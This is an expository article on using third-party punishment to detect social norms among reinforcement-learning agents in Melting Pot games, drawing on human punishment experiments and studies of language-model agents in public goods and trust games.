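# Third-party punishment as evidence of norms among reinforcement-learning agents

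## Norms, sanctions and the zapping beam

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Some researchers use it to study social norms, the shared standards of approved behavior that guide a group without the force of law. The agents in these studies have no language, so the researchers look for norms in how the agents treat one another, especially in which behavior they punish. Agents usually punish one another with a short-range beam, and a hit from it is called a zap.

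In a typical case from the game Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents move about a field of 348 berry plants, most of which bear red berries. One agent replants an unripe red berry as blue. Another agent, a few squares away, fires its beam at the planter, which stands frozen for 25 time steps with a visible mark on it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) gives the full rules.

When a group grows red berries and a bystander zaps an agent that planted blue, that single zap is not enough to show that the bystander was enforcing a norm. It may have frozen a rival to get a ripe berry that lay between them, or it may fire at any agent within range, whatever its color. It may also be the only agent in the group that zaps blue planters, or the field may have been red only for the moment, without the group having settled on a color. Agapiou and colleagues describe the beam as usable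 "either as a punishment mechanism or as a way to compete over berries".

### Several learners in one world

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given everything the agent has observed and done. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more probable. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Agapiou and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 per step, so a berry a hundred steps away is worth a little over a third of a berry now. The policies are neural networks that take in a small color image, and each agent trains for a billion steps. Nobody gives the agents the rules of the game, so they also have to learn what the beam does.

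Such a world is formally called a partially observed general-sum Markov game. It has $N$ players and a set of states $S$. In state $s$ each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$ determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player then receives its own reward $r_i$. "Partially observed" means that player $i$ observes only part of the state, usually a window of 11 by 11 squares that reaches nine rows ahead and one row behind. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not cancel out, as they do in chess, or coincide.

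Agents observe only part of their environment, so they can easily miss an act they might punish. Allelopathic Harvest keeps past behavior visible for a while by giving each agent's avatar the color of the berry it last planted. The avatar may revert to a neutral color when the agent eats.

Other learners change the problem in a more basic way, because their policies are part of each agent's environment and shift during training. Planting blue may carry no penalty early in training and a large one later, once the other agents have learned to zap blue planters. Punishment can shape a group's behavior in this way without any agent having a concept of a rule.

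### Free riding, and the patterns a group can settle on

Clean Up, another game with a beam, shows why a group might benefit from punishment. Seven agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and past a certain threshold they stop growing. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each agent gets the most reward when the others do the cleaning. An agent that collects apples without ever cleaning is a free rider. If all seven are free riders, the river fills with pollution and the apples stop growing. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone ends up worse off when each individual does what is best for itself.

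Ordinary learners do badly on Clean Up. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained several standard algorithms on it, and only the variants rewarded for the group's average return learned policies significantly better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues got the same result a year later.

Allelopathic Harvest adds the problem of choosing which color of berry to grow. An unripe berry's chance of ripening in a given step is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the number of plants of its color. With the three colors evenly mixed, 116 plants each, a field of unripe berries yields about $348 \times 116 \times 5 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.20$ ripe berries per step. A single-color field yields about 0.61, three times as many, so every agent gains from one. But half the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for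 any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, and a game may have several. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) treat single-color fields as the likely equilibria of Allelopathic Harvest, including an all-blue field, though no agent prefers blue to red or green. They distinguish two obstacles to reaching any of these equilibria. The start-up problem occurs early, when too few agents work toward the same color for the effort to be worthwhile. The free-rider problem occurs later, when most agents contribute and each is better off eating while the rest plant.

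### The beam as a sanction

A sanction is an act by which one agent lowers (or raises) another's reward in response to its behavior. In Allelopathic Harvest, the first zap marks its target and keeps it from eating for 25 steps, but takes away no points. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points, the value of five berries of its favorite color. If no second zap comes, the mark fades. Zapping also puts the zapper at a small disadvantage, because the beam needs four steps to recover and, in the version that Vinitsky and colleagues use, an agent can't move in the step in which it fires.

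The beam works differently in other games, so zap counts can't be compared directly across games. In Clean Up, one hit removes the target for 50 steps. In Territory, a game about claiming land, a hit removes the target for the rest of the episode and frees all its land for others to claim, which gives agents an obvious motive to zap. In a family of games called "in the Matrix", a hit only starts a round of a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it need not be a punishment.

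Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as a moment when one agent could sanction another, which in their games means the other is within range of the beam. They record a zap as disapproval and the absence of one as approval. This is useful because zaps can be measured as a fraction of opportunities, but it is coarse, because an agent that ignores its neighbor while eating is recorded as approving of whatever the neighbor did.

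The same definition counts every zap as disapproval, whatever caused it. Vinitsky and colleagues know that agents also zap to win berries, and they compare the beam to a car horn, which drivers use both to admonish and to warn. They argue that a driver may feel punished either way, and that what matters is how the overall pattern of honking changes driving. This seems right as an account of learning, since a freeze affects the target the same way whether it came from a rival or a critic, but it is weaker as evidence of a norm. Rivalry zaps, which benefit the zapper directly, would occur even in a group with no standard of behavior.

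### Melting Pot and its score

Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up both belong to Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021 with more than 80 test scenarios and expanded in 2022 to more than 250. Each scenario combines a physical world, called the substrate, with a background population of agents that the agents under test, called the focal population, have never met. The focal agents may train in the substrate for any length of time beforehand, but they can't train further during the test. In some scenarios they are the majority, while in others they are visitors and the scenario tests whether they can pick up the residents' conventions.

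The standard score is the focal per-capita return. With $m$ focal players, and $R_i$ for the total reward that player $i$ can expect over an episode, it is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} R_i .$$

The designers then rescale it so that the worst agent they tested in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Sanctioning affects this score only by changing the focal agents' own rewards. A 10-point fine lowers the average if it falls on a focal agent but has no direct effect if it falls on a background agent. Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures, the background population's average reward and how equally that reward is spread, and neither involves counting zaps.

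One scenario in Allelopathic Harvest comes close to testing enforcement. Two visitors who plant red or green join fourteen focal agents, and Agapiou and colleagues write that these residents should sanction visitors who plant against the established convention. But the scenario's score is the reward that the residents collect, so a group that never zaps anyone could outscore one that punishes every deviation. For one Clean Up scenario, the designers warn that some populations may punish too much and earn little. The software logs an event when one player zaps another, and researchers could use these events to study norms, but they have to build the measure themselves.

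### Regularity, convention, norm

All agents in Clean Up reliably walk to the orchard. This is a behavioral regularity, not a norm, because they go to get the apples, and each would go even if there were no other agents.

Driving on the right is different, because it makes sense only if others do it too. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) quotes the economist Peyton Young's definition of a convention as a pattern to which everyone conforms, expects others to conform, and wants to conform given that the others do. Melting Pot includes a simple version in the game Pure Coordination, where two agents that meet earn a reward only to the extent that they have collected the same one of three colors, no matter which. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines conventions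 by the weight of precedent, so the behavior would be different if the precedents had been different. If the others in Pure Coordination start collecting a different color, an agent should switch too, whereas an orchard remains a good place to look for apples whatever the precedent.

A convention in this sense needs no punishment to sustain it, since anyone who drives on the left alone suffers for it anyway. Not littering does seem to need support. Carrying trash to a bin takes individual effort and benefits everyone, so the temptation to drop it remains even when all others comply. Mahmoud and colleagues call norms of this type essential norms. They also distinguish what most people do from what most people approve of. These can differ, since a street may be full of litter that nearly everyone who lives there resents. Counting behavior shows only what most people do. Punishment is one of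 the few observable signs of what they approve of, at least among agents that can't speak. Accounts differ on whether sanctions, expectations or attitudes make a standard a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and their co-authors choose sanctions in their 2026 theory. They call behavior normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, one that holds even among strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite.

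When agents in Allelopathic Harvest produce a red field, their choice of red over green is largely a convention, but they would need a norm to plant at all when they could be eating.

### The two-part criterion

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) cites two papers as examples of the empirical study of norms among deep reinforcement learners. In one of them, Vinitsky and colleagues test for a norm by checking whether the group has settled on a stable pattern of behavior and whether departures from that pattern draw disapproval. To check stability, they plot the shares of red, green and blue plants over the course of training and see whether the mixture stops changing. To check disapproval, they estimate how likely an agent of each color is to be zapped. They then compare agents in the dominant color with agents in the neutral color, who are usually free riding,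 and with agents who planted the second most common color. They developed the test for agents built on the Classifier Norm Model, which gives them a motive to punish what their group punishes, but the test does not depend on that design.

The criterion requires both a stable pattern of behavior and punishment for departing from it. Walking to the orchard is stable, but it isn't a norm because agents have no reason to zap one another for staying away. A free-for-all over berries isn't a norm either, because agents zap one another often but have no settled pattern for the zaps to protect. The criterion doesn't specify who does the punishing.

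An agent punishes directly when it responds to behavior that harmed it, for example by zapping a neighbor that replanted the red berries it was waiting to eat. Third-party punishment comes from an agent that the behavior did not harm and that gains nothing material by punishing. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) uses the term in the same sense for experiments with people, in which the violation does not affect the third party's payoff. Punishment by a victim is weak evidence of a norm, because self-defense or retaliation would produce it even in a group with no shared standard. A third party has no loss to avenge or prevent, so its punishment is more likely to be a response to the kind of behavior it observed.

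Third parties with no stake in a violation are hard to find in these games, however. If one agent turns a red plant blue in a field with 250 red plants and 49 each of green and blue, the ripening rule implies a loss of about $5 \times 10^{-6} \times (250^2 + 49^2 - 249^2 - 50^2) = 0.002$ ripe berries per step, treating every plant as unripe. Over a thousand steps that is two berries, or an eighth of a berry for each of the sixteen agents. The bystander in the opening case was therefore also harmed, though very slightly. If it had truly had nothing at stake, its zap would be hard to explain, because an agent that learns only from its own reward should in time give up an action that uses up a step and brings it nothing. Where such zaps persist after long training, either they increase the agent's reward in some way that the observer has missed, or the designer has added a reward for them.

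## Third-party punishment in experiments with people and with language models

People will pay to punish a stranger whose behavior did not affect them, even when they expect nothing in return. Fehr and Fischbacher measured how much students in Zurich would pay, and they proposed using such punishment to identify a group's norms. Researchers who infer norms from learning agents' zaps reason in much the same way.

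### Paying to punish a stranger

The basic experiment adds an observer to the dictator game, in which a dictator decides how much money to give to a passive recipient. The dictator starts with 100 points, the recipient with none and the observer with 50. The dictator gives away 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. The observer can then assign "deduction points", each of which takes one point from the observer and three from the dictator. Sixty-six students played once and anonymously, 22 of them as observers, and the instructions did not contain the words "punish" or "sanction".

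Observers had to say how many deduction points they would assign for each possible transfer before they learned which one the dictator had chosen. This method gives data even on transfers that dictators rarely choose, though people may feel less anger at a hypothetical slight than at a real one.

With no later round to influence, an observer who cared only about money would never assign a point. Yet about 60% of observers assigned some at each transfer below 50. They spent 14 points on average on a dictator who gave nothing, and the amount fell steadily to almost zero for one who gave half. For a transfer of $t$ points, average spending was roughly

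$$p(t) \approx 0.28 \times (50 - t).$$

For each 10 points that a dictator held back, observers therefore assigned another 2.8 deduction points, which reduced the dictator's payoff by 8.4 points. A dictator who gave nothing still ended up with slightly more than one who split equally, about 58 points compared with 50. Fehr and Fischbacher also asked recipients to predict the punishment, and their predictions were close to what the observers imposed.

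The curve also shows that observers treated the equal split as the standard for an acceptable transfer, because punishment fades out at that point. In a later version, where dictators could give more than half, punishment for doing so was negligible.

In a second game, two players each hold 10 points and either keep them or pass them to the other, in which case the experimenter triples them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each player does better by keeping but both do better if both give. Of 24 observers, 46% punished a player who kept the points while the partner gave, and average spending was 3.35 points. When both players kept their points, only 21% punished, and average spending was 0.58 points on each player. Hardly anyone punished a player who gave. Observers thus spent almost six times as much to punish the same act when the partner had cooperated, which suggests a norm of cooperating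 with those who cooperate.

### Why the observer should have no stake

Fehr and Fischbacher argue that third parties' sanctions "reveal the truly normative standards of behavior" because third parties are not retaliating. They also point out that victims alone could enforce few norms. For example, nobody in particular suffers when one citizen fails to vote, and a shirker in a large team does each colleague very little harm.

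An observer with no stake in the violation may still have other motives for punishing. In the dictator game the observer has 50 points, and a dictator who gives less than half has more. Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 theory holds that people will pay to narrow such gaps, and each deduction point narrows this one by two. Observers with that preference would punish stingy dictators without any idea of a rule. The theory cannot explain punishment when both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma keep their points, because the observer then has 40 points and the players have only 25 each. Some observers punished anyway, but only five of the 24 (21%).

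People may also punish cheats to gain a reputation for being trustworthy. Researchers use anonymous one-shot games to try to rule out this motive. Future benefits from punishing are harder to rule out in a game like Clean Up, where agents meet the same neighbors for a whole episode.

Third parties also punished much less than victims did. In a further experiment with 92 students, recipients could punish their own dictator in one condition and a stranger's dictator in another. Fehr and Fischbacher arranged the groups so that no two recipients could trade favors by punishing each other's dictators. For every 10 points held back, recipients assigned 4.5 deduction points to their own dictator but 2.1 to someone else's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, punishment by victims made defection unprofitable, but punishment by a single third party did not. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*,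 repeat the original study's caution that this weakness could be an artifact of having only one third party, since several together might make a violation unprofitable.

How much of the wider evidence on punishment one can use depends on whether the punishers were victims or third parties. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (2013) objects that in many experiments the target had harmed the punisher along with others, so the punishment could have been revenge. It adds that people invest noticeably little in punishing when similar experiments exclude revenge.

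### Norms that go unpunished

Field evidence makes it doubtful that a group that rarely punishes has few norms, which is what we would expect if punishment were the sign of a norm. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the third-party game in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. The villagers were substantially less willing to punish than the students. They were also less willing to punish in the ultimatum game, where a recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Most villagers accepted offers of zero.

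How people punish also depends on what they see others do. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026), 314 adults in Quebec read short descriptions of norm violations, such as a parent swearing at a daycare center, and chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. At the start they chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They then saw how 22 other people had reacted to new violations. Fifteen of the 22 reactions were of one type, such as gossip. Afterwards the participants chose that type more often, even for violations they had not seen anyone react to.

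Participants were answering about imagined situations, and 293 of the 314 were women, so the 73% can't be taken as a general rate. But it shows that silence can be a misleading sign of approval. Vinitsky and colleagues count an unused chance to zap as approval, and the same coding would count most of the Quebec answers as approval of norm violations.

### Punishing people who contribute

Frequent punishment can mislead as well, because people sometimes punish those who help the group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. It used a public goods game, a social dilemma like the one in Clean Up but without the river and the orchard. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed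 it. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$, the round's earnings before any punishment are

$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4 \sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j .$$

A contributed token returns only 0.4 to its owner, so each player always earns the most by keeping everything. If all four keep everything, each earns 20, but if all four contribute everything, each earns 32.

The groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to 10 deduction points. Each point again cost the punisher one token and the target three. Nobody learned who had punished them.

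Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. They found it in every city, though rarely in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some cities, punishers treated these players as harshly as those who contributed less than the punisher. Punishment of lower contributors differed only weakly between cities.

With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and the cities with the most antisocial punishment had the lowest contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Contributions in Melbourne averaged 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, compared with 6.4 and 5.7 in Athens. Punishment raised contributions at least weakly in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

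These punishers are not third parties in the usual sense, since everyone in the group has a stake in everyone else's contribution. But a player who punishes a generous contributor was not harmed by the contribution and pays to punish, so an analyst who looked only at harm and cost would mistake that player for an impartial enforcer. The analyst would also need to look at earlier rounds. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, which fits revenge against those who had probably punished them. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers played only once, so they had no earlier punishment to avenge.

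Herrmann and colleagues suggest that, besides revenge, antisocial punishment may come from a taste for dominance, resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, or a wish for everyone to behave alike. Punishing people for behaving differently would itself enforce a norm, though an unhelpful one. Punishment does seem connected to norms at the level of whole societies. Where survey respondents more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, players punished low contributors more and high contributors less. Antisocial punishment was also harsher where the rule of law was weak.

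The label "antisocial" can hide what the group as a whole punishes, though, because it depends on how the target's contribution compares with the punisher's. If two players each contribute 2 tokens and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial even though the target is close to being a free rider. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalyzed the same data to test whether people who contributed more in absolute terms received more punishment. They did not in any city. Each extra token generally reduced the punishment by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, but in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relation. Players who contributed nothing also punished others who contributed nothing, so a punisher need not follow the standard that the punishment supports.

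Both findings can be true. Some players punished people more generous than themselves, often enough to damage cooperation, while players in most cities still punished low contributors more heavily. A claim about whom a group of agents punishes likewise depends on whether the researcher compares the target with the punisher or with the rest of the group.

### What a stated norm adds

Even when the right people are punished, they may not learn what they did wrong. A player who contributed 8 tokens and lost 6 to punishment can't tell whether the punisher wanted 10 tokens, wanted 20 or was taking revenge. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when punishers can also say what they want.

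In the experiment, 144 students in Valencia played 30 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four, with 12 groups in each of three treatments. The treatments differed only in rounds 11 to 20. In one, players could assign deduction points at the usual one-to-three price. In another, they could send a free message, "One should contribute X", and choose one of three reasons for it. The reasons were that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. In the third treatment, players could do both.

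| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Rounds 1–10, before | Rounds 16–20, during | Rounds 21–30, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Punishment and message | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

By rounds 16 to 20, groups that could both punish and send messages contributed 36% more than groups that could only punish and 46% more than groups that could only send messages. (The paper gives 52% for the second comparison, which doesn't match the averages it reports.) Groups that could only punish did so more than five times as often as groups with both tools. As a result, groups with both tools earned 31% more over rounds 11 to 20 than those that could only punish.

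However, the groups that could only punish were already about two tokens lower before the treatments began. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was about half the size of the later gap between the two treatments, so the fall in punishment is the firmer result.

Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a message tells people what the norm is and that punishment keeps it prominent in their minds. Contributions soon declined when players could only send messages, and when they could only punish, they had to find the expected contribution by trial and error. The design can't fully separate the effect of a norm from that of a threat, because one of the three reasons players could give in a message was a warning of consequences. But when players could both send messages and punish, they mostly chose the reason that everyone would be better off.

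An agent with a zapping beam is like the players who could only punish. It can penalize a neighbor's behavior but can't tell the neighbor which behavior it is penalizing, so the neighbor has to infer this from repeated zaps.

### Language models as observers

Language models can read the rules of such a game and give reasons for their choices, so researchers have begun to run the human experiments on them. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treat third-party punishment as people do. It repeated a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues that tested whether people trust those who punish.

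In the first stage, an agent, the observer, watches a player keep all of a $10 endowment and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. In the second stage, a new agent decides how much money to entrust to the observer. The experimenter triples the amount, and the observer chooses how much to return. If punishing signals good character, the new agent should entrust more to observers who punished, and those observers should return more.

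Unlike people, the simplest agents all punished. Rates varied only after Cross and colleagues gave each agent a persona, with a background and personality traits. The agents still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally until the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was. With both additions, they entrusted 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, compared with 62% and 45% among people. The punishers also returned more than non-punishers, 55% against 45%.

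The researchers then varied whether the new agent would learn about the punishment. The share of observers who punished was about a quarter lower when they knew their choice would stay private (48.9%) than when they knew it would be public (64.8%). Cross and colleagues attribute the drop to concern for reputation and the punishment that remained to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness.

The first half of that reading is reasonable, since only the publicity changed. The second half claims more than the design can support. The player in the first stage always kept everything, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would have punished a fair player. An agent that punished every player, fair or not, would have produced the same rate of punishment in private. The rate also depends heavily on the personas, because agents without them punished every time. The persona prompt also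 introduced the idea of fairness before the agent chose, by asking it to describe its approach to "trust and fairness" versus maximizing its own payoff.

### Language models that punish contributors

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) does compare targets who behaved differently. Teo ran the public goods game from the 16-city study on six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The models had the same endowment, return from the pot and price of punishment as the students.

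To see whom the models punished, Teo regressed the punishment $P_j$ that each agent $j$ received on its own contribution $c_j$, using the line $P_j = a + b\,c_j$. A positive slope $b$ means that contributing more brings more punishment. The slope was 0.62 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion.

| Parameters | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 only | Change in final-round contribution when punishment is available |
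|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

The reanalysis by Andrews is a closer comparison for the positive slopes than the antisocial punishment among students that Teo cites, because it also relates punishment to the target's own contribution. In three of the models, punishment rose with the target's contribution, which did not happen among students in any city. Punishment also did not support cooperation at any model size. Final-round contributions fell slightly when punishment was available, whereas they rose by about 12 tokens in the human data that Teo uses for comparison.

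Revenge doesn't explain the models' behavior. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next, and two of the three positive slopes were already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo suggests that the models single out the most conspicuous contributor. A simpler explanation may be the format of the prompt, which lists each of the other players' contributions and then asks for a number for each player. A small model could produce a positive slope just by giving larger numbers to players whose contributions were larger.

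Teo treats the slopes as a secondary observation that needs replication. They change direction with model size and shift substantially with the prompt's word for the penalty (punishment, deduction, fee or points). His program also recorded zero punishment for any reply it could not read, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. He expects these false zeros to have little effect on the slopes, but that holds only if unreadable replies were about equally common at every level of contribution by the target. The models are also small by current standards, and only the largest clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

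## How to tell targeted punishment from general aggression

In a public goods game, every player can punish every other player in every round, so researchers can directly compare how much punishment high and low contributors receive. Agents that punish with a beam, however, can only hit others within a few squares, so a free rider in a crowded orchard may be hit more often than an agent cleaning the river alone, simply because more agents are in range.

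The total number of zaps doesn't distinguish targeted punishment from general aggression. In the experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, groups of agents built on the Classifier Norm Model earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners. Yet they zapped about as often as the ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest, and more often in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. If zapping explains the higher earnings, the difference must lie in whom the agents zapped and when.

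### From a log of zaps to a rate

A log of zaps has no entries for the chances that agents passed up, so the researcher has to reconstruct these from the agents' positions. Vinitsky and colleagues count an opportunity whenever one agent's beam is ready and another agent is in range, and then check whether the first agent fires on the next step. Their beam covers a strip three squares wide and three squares long, and it stops at the first agent in its path. A few rows of such a log might look like this (the entries are invented):

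| Step | Agent with the opportunity | Target | Target's color | Ripe berry close to both? | Zap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 3 | 9 | gray | yes | yes |
| 412 | 5 | 9 | gray | no | no |
| 413 | 5 | 11 | red | no | no |

At step 413, agent 3 still has agent 9 in front of it, but its beam is recovering, so it gets no row.

The researcher then groups the rows by what the target has been doing. If there are $n_b$ opportunities against agents that show behavior $b$, and the agent with the opportunity fires in $z_b$ of them, the zap rate for that behavior is

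$$r_b = \frac{z_b}{n_b}.$$

The zap rate has to come from the whole log, not from training batches. Vinitsky and colleagues train part of their agent on batches of 32 zaps and 1,024 missed opportunities. They chose that ratio for training, so a rate computed from such a batch would be about 3% for any population, however often its agents zapped each other.

Subtracting one behavior's zap rate from another's shows how much extra risk an agent takes on by switching behavior, which is what matters to a learner. The logarithm of the ratio, $\ln(r_1 / r_2)$, shows how selective the zapping is. Suppose one group zaps free riders at 3% of opportunities and planters at 1%, while another zaps free riders at 22% and planters at 20%. The difference is two percentage points in both groups, but the log ratio is 1.10 in the first and 0.10 in the second, where agents zap free riders and planters at nearly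 the same rate. The log ratio is undefined when one behavior draws no zaps and unreliable when there are only a few.

Ordinary formulas for statistical error will make either comparison look more certain than it is. Two agents that face each other for ten steps produce ten rows each that are nearly one observation repeated. It is safer to compute one figure per independent training run and compare the runs. Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups of each type in Allelopathic Harvest, which is enough for this.

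Pooling the runs by color would also be a mistake, because planting blue is a deviation in a group that grows red berries but conformity in a group that grows blue ones. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore report the two differences relative to each group's dominant color.

### Bayes' rule, and why color stands in for behavior

Vinitsky and colleagues obtain the zap rate for each color by Bayes' rule, which turns the share of zaps that hit a color into the chance that an agent of that color gets zapped:

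$$p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{color}) = \frac{p(\text{color} \mid \text{zapped}) \; p(\text{zapped})}{p(\text{color})}.$$

In an invented log of 10,000 opportunities to zap, half of them against gray agents, agents zapped 550 times and hit gray agents 410 times. Then $p(\text{gray} \mid \text{zapped}) = 410/550 = 0.745$, $p(\text{zapped}) = 0.055$ and $p(\text{gray}) = 0.5$, so the zap rate for gray agents is $0.745 \times 0.055 / 0.5 = 0.082$. Dividing the 410 zaps by the 5,000 opportunities against gray agents gives the same 8.2%.

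Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if all three quantities describe the same set of opportunities. Suppose gray agents are a fifth of the population but account for half the opportunities because they crowd around the berries. Using their share of the population in the denominator would give 20.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Vinitsky and colleagues refer readers to their appendix for details of the calculation, but the appendix doesn't include them, so it is unclear which share they used.

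Color is a convenient label because it shows what an agent did recently, even if nobody was watching. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to inferring from the chocolate on a child's face that the child stole a cookie.

An agent's color can lag behind its behavior. In one version of Clean Up, an agent that has cleaned can eat 20 apples in a row before the next one turns it gray, so some agents that still have a cleaner's color are already free riding. In Allelopathic Harvest, eating turns an agent gray only some of the time. When color mislabels some targets, the measured difference in how often free riders and workers are punished will usually be smaller than the real one.

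### Two populations with the same zap rates

Even a correct zap rate may not distinguish targeted punishment from general aggression. Vinitsky and colleagues found that a classifier could accurately predict zaps from a single image, and inferred that the agents' early behavior followed a simple rule. They suggest the rule might be to zap agents that could compete for a visible berry, or to zap agents of a particular color. Both rules can produce the same zap rate, but only the second would target a kind of behavior.

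In an invented example with two populations, the agents in each have 5,000 opportunities to zap free riders and 5,000 to zap planters. Free riders are usually near ripe berries that others also want, while planters are usually elsewhere. The "competitors" zap anyone at 10% of opportunities near a contested berry and 1% elsewhere. The "enforcers" ignore the berries and zap free riders at 8.2% of opportunities and planters at 2.8%, wherever they are.

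| Target and place | Opportunities | Zaps by competitors | Zaps by enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders near a contested berry | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 328 (8.2%) |
| Free riders elsewhere | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 82 (8.2%) |
| **All free riders** | **5,000** | **410 (8.2%)** | **410 (8.2%)** |
| Planters near a contested berry | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| Planters elsewhere | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 112 (2.8%) |
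| **All planters** | **5,000** | **140 (2.8%)** | **140 (2.8%)** |

In both populations the difference is 5.4 percentage points and the log ratio is 1.07. The competitors' gap comes entirely from where free riders are located, while the enforcers' gap is targeted sanctioning, meaning that agents zap one kind of behavior more often than others when opportunity and stakes are equal.

Splitting the opportunities by place reveals which population is which. To get back to a single figure for each behavior, the researcher can average its rates near and away from berries, giving both behaviors the same mix of places:

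$$r_b^{\text{adj}} = \sum_{\ell} p(\text{zapped} \mid b, \ell) \; p(\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the place and $p(\ell)$ is its share of all opportunities, here one half each. The competitors' adjusted rate is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 5.5\%$ for free riders and planters alike. The enforcers' rates stay at 8.2% and 2.8%.

This is the adjustment formula from causal statistics, which *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) applies to single agents. The researchers trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. The first agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor (grass or sand) matched the side the pill was on, while the second trained on every combination. In mazes where floor and pill matched, both agents went to the correct side at least 98% of the time, so watching them there could not have revealed that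 the first had learned to follow the floor. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, the second agent still found it almost every time, but the first did so only about half the time.

The adjustment works only if the log contains every combination. If free riders never leave the berries, no one can zap them elsewhere, so the rate at which they would be zapped there can't be estimated. The categories also have to be narrow enough. "Near a berry" may include both free riders one step from a berry and planters three steps away, who compete less for it. A better record would include how far the zapper and the target are from the berry and how much the berry is worth to the zapper, since agents prefer different colors.

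The unadjusted gap in zapping rates is still a fair measure of the pressure on free riders. Free riders among the competitors get zapped more because free riding takes them to the places where fights occur, and they might learn to free ride less as a result. The adjusted gap is better evidence that agents zap them for free riding.

Both figures are averages over the whole group, so there will also be a gap between them if one agent in sixteen constantly zaps gray agents and the others zap at random. Computing the rates separately for each zapper shows whether most of the group shares the pattern.

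### Other sources of a misleading gap

Retaliation can look like targeted punishment if free riders also start more fights, because their victims then zap them more often for the attacks rather than for free riding. To check for this, the researcher can recompute the rates without the opportunities in which the target had recently zapped the potential punisher. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, "recently" has to cover more than 25 steps, because an agent that has been hit can't act for that long.

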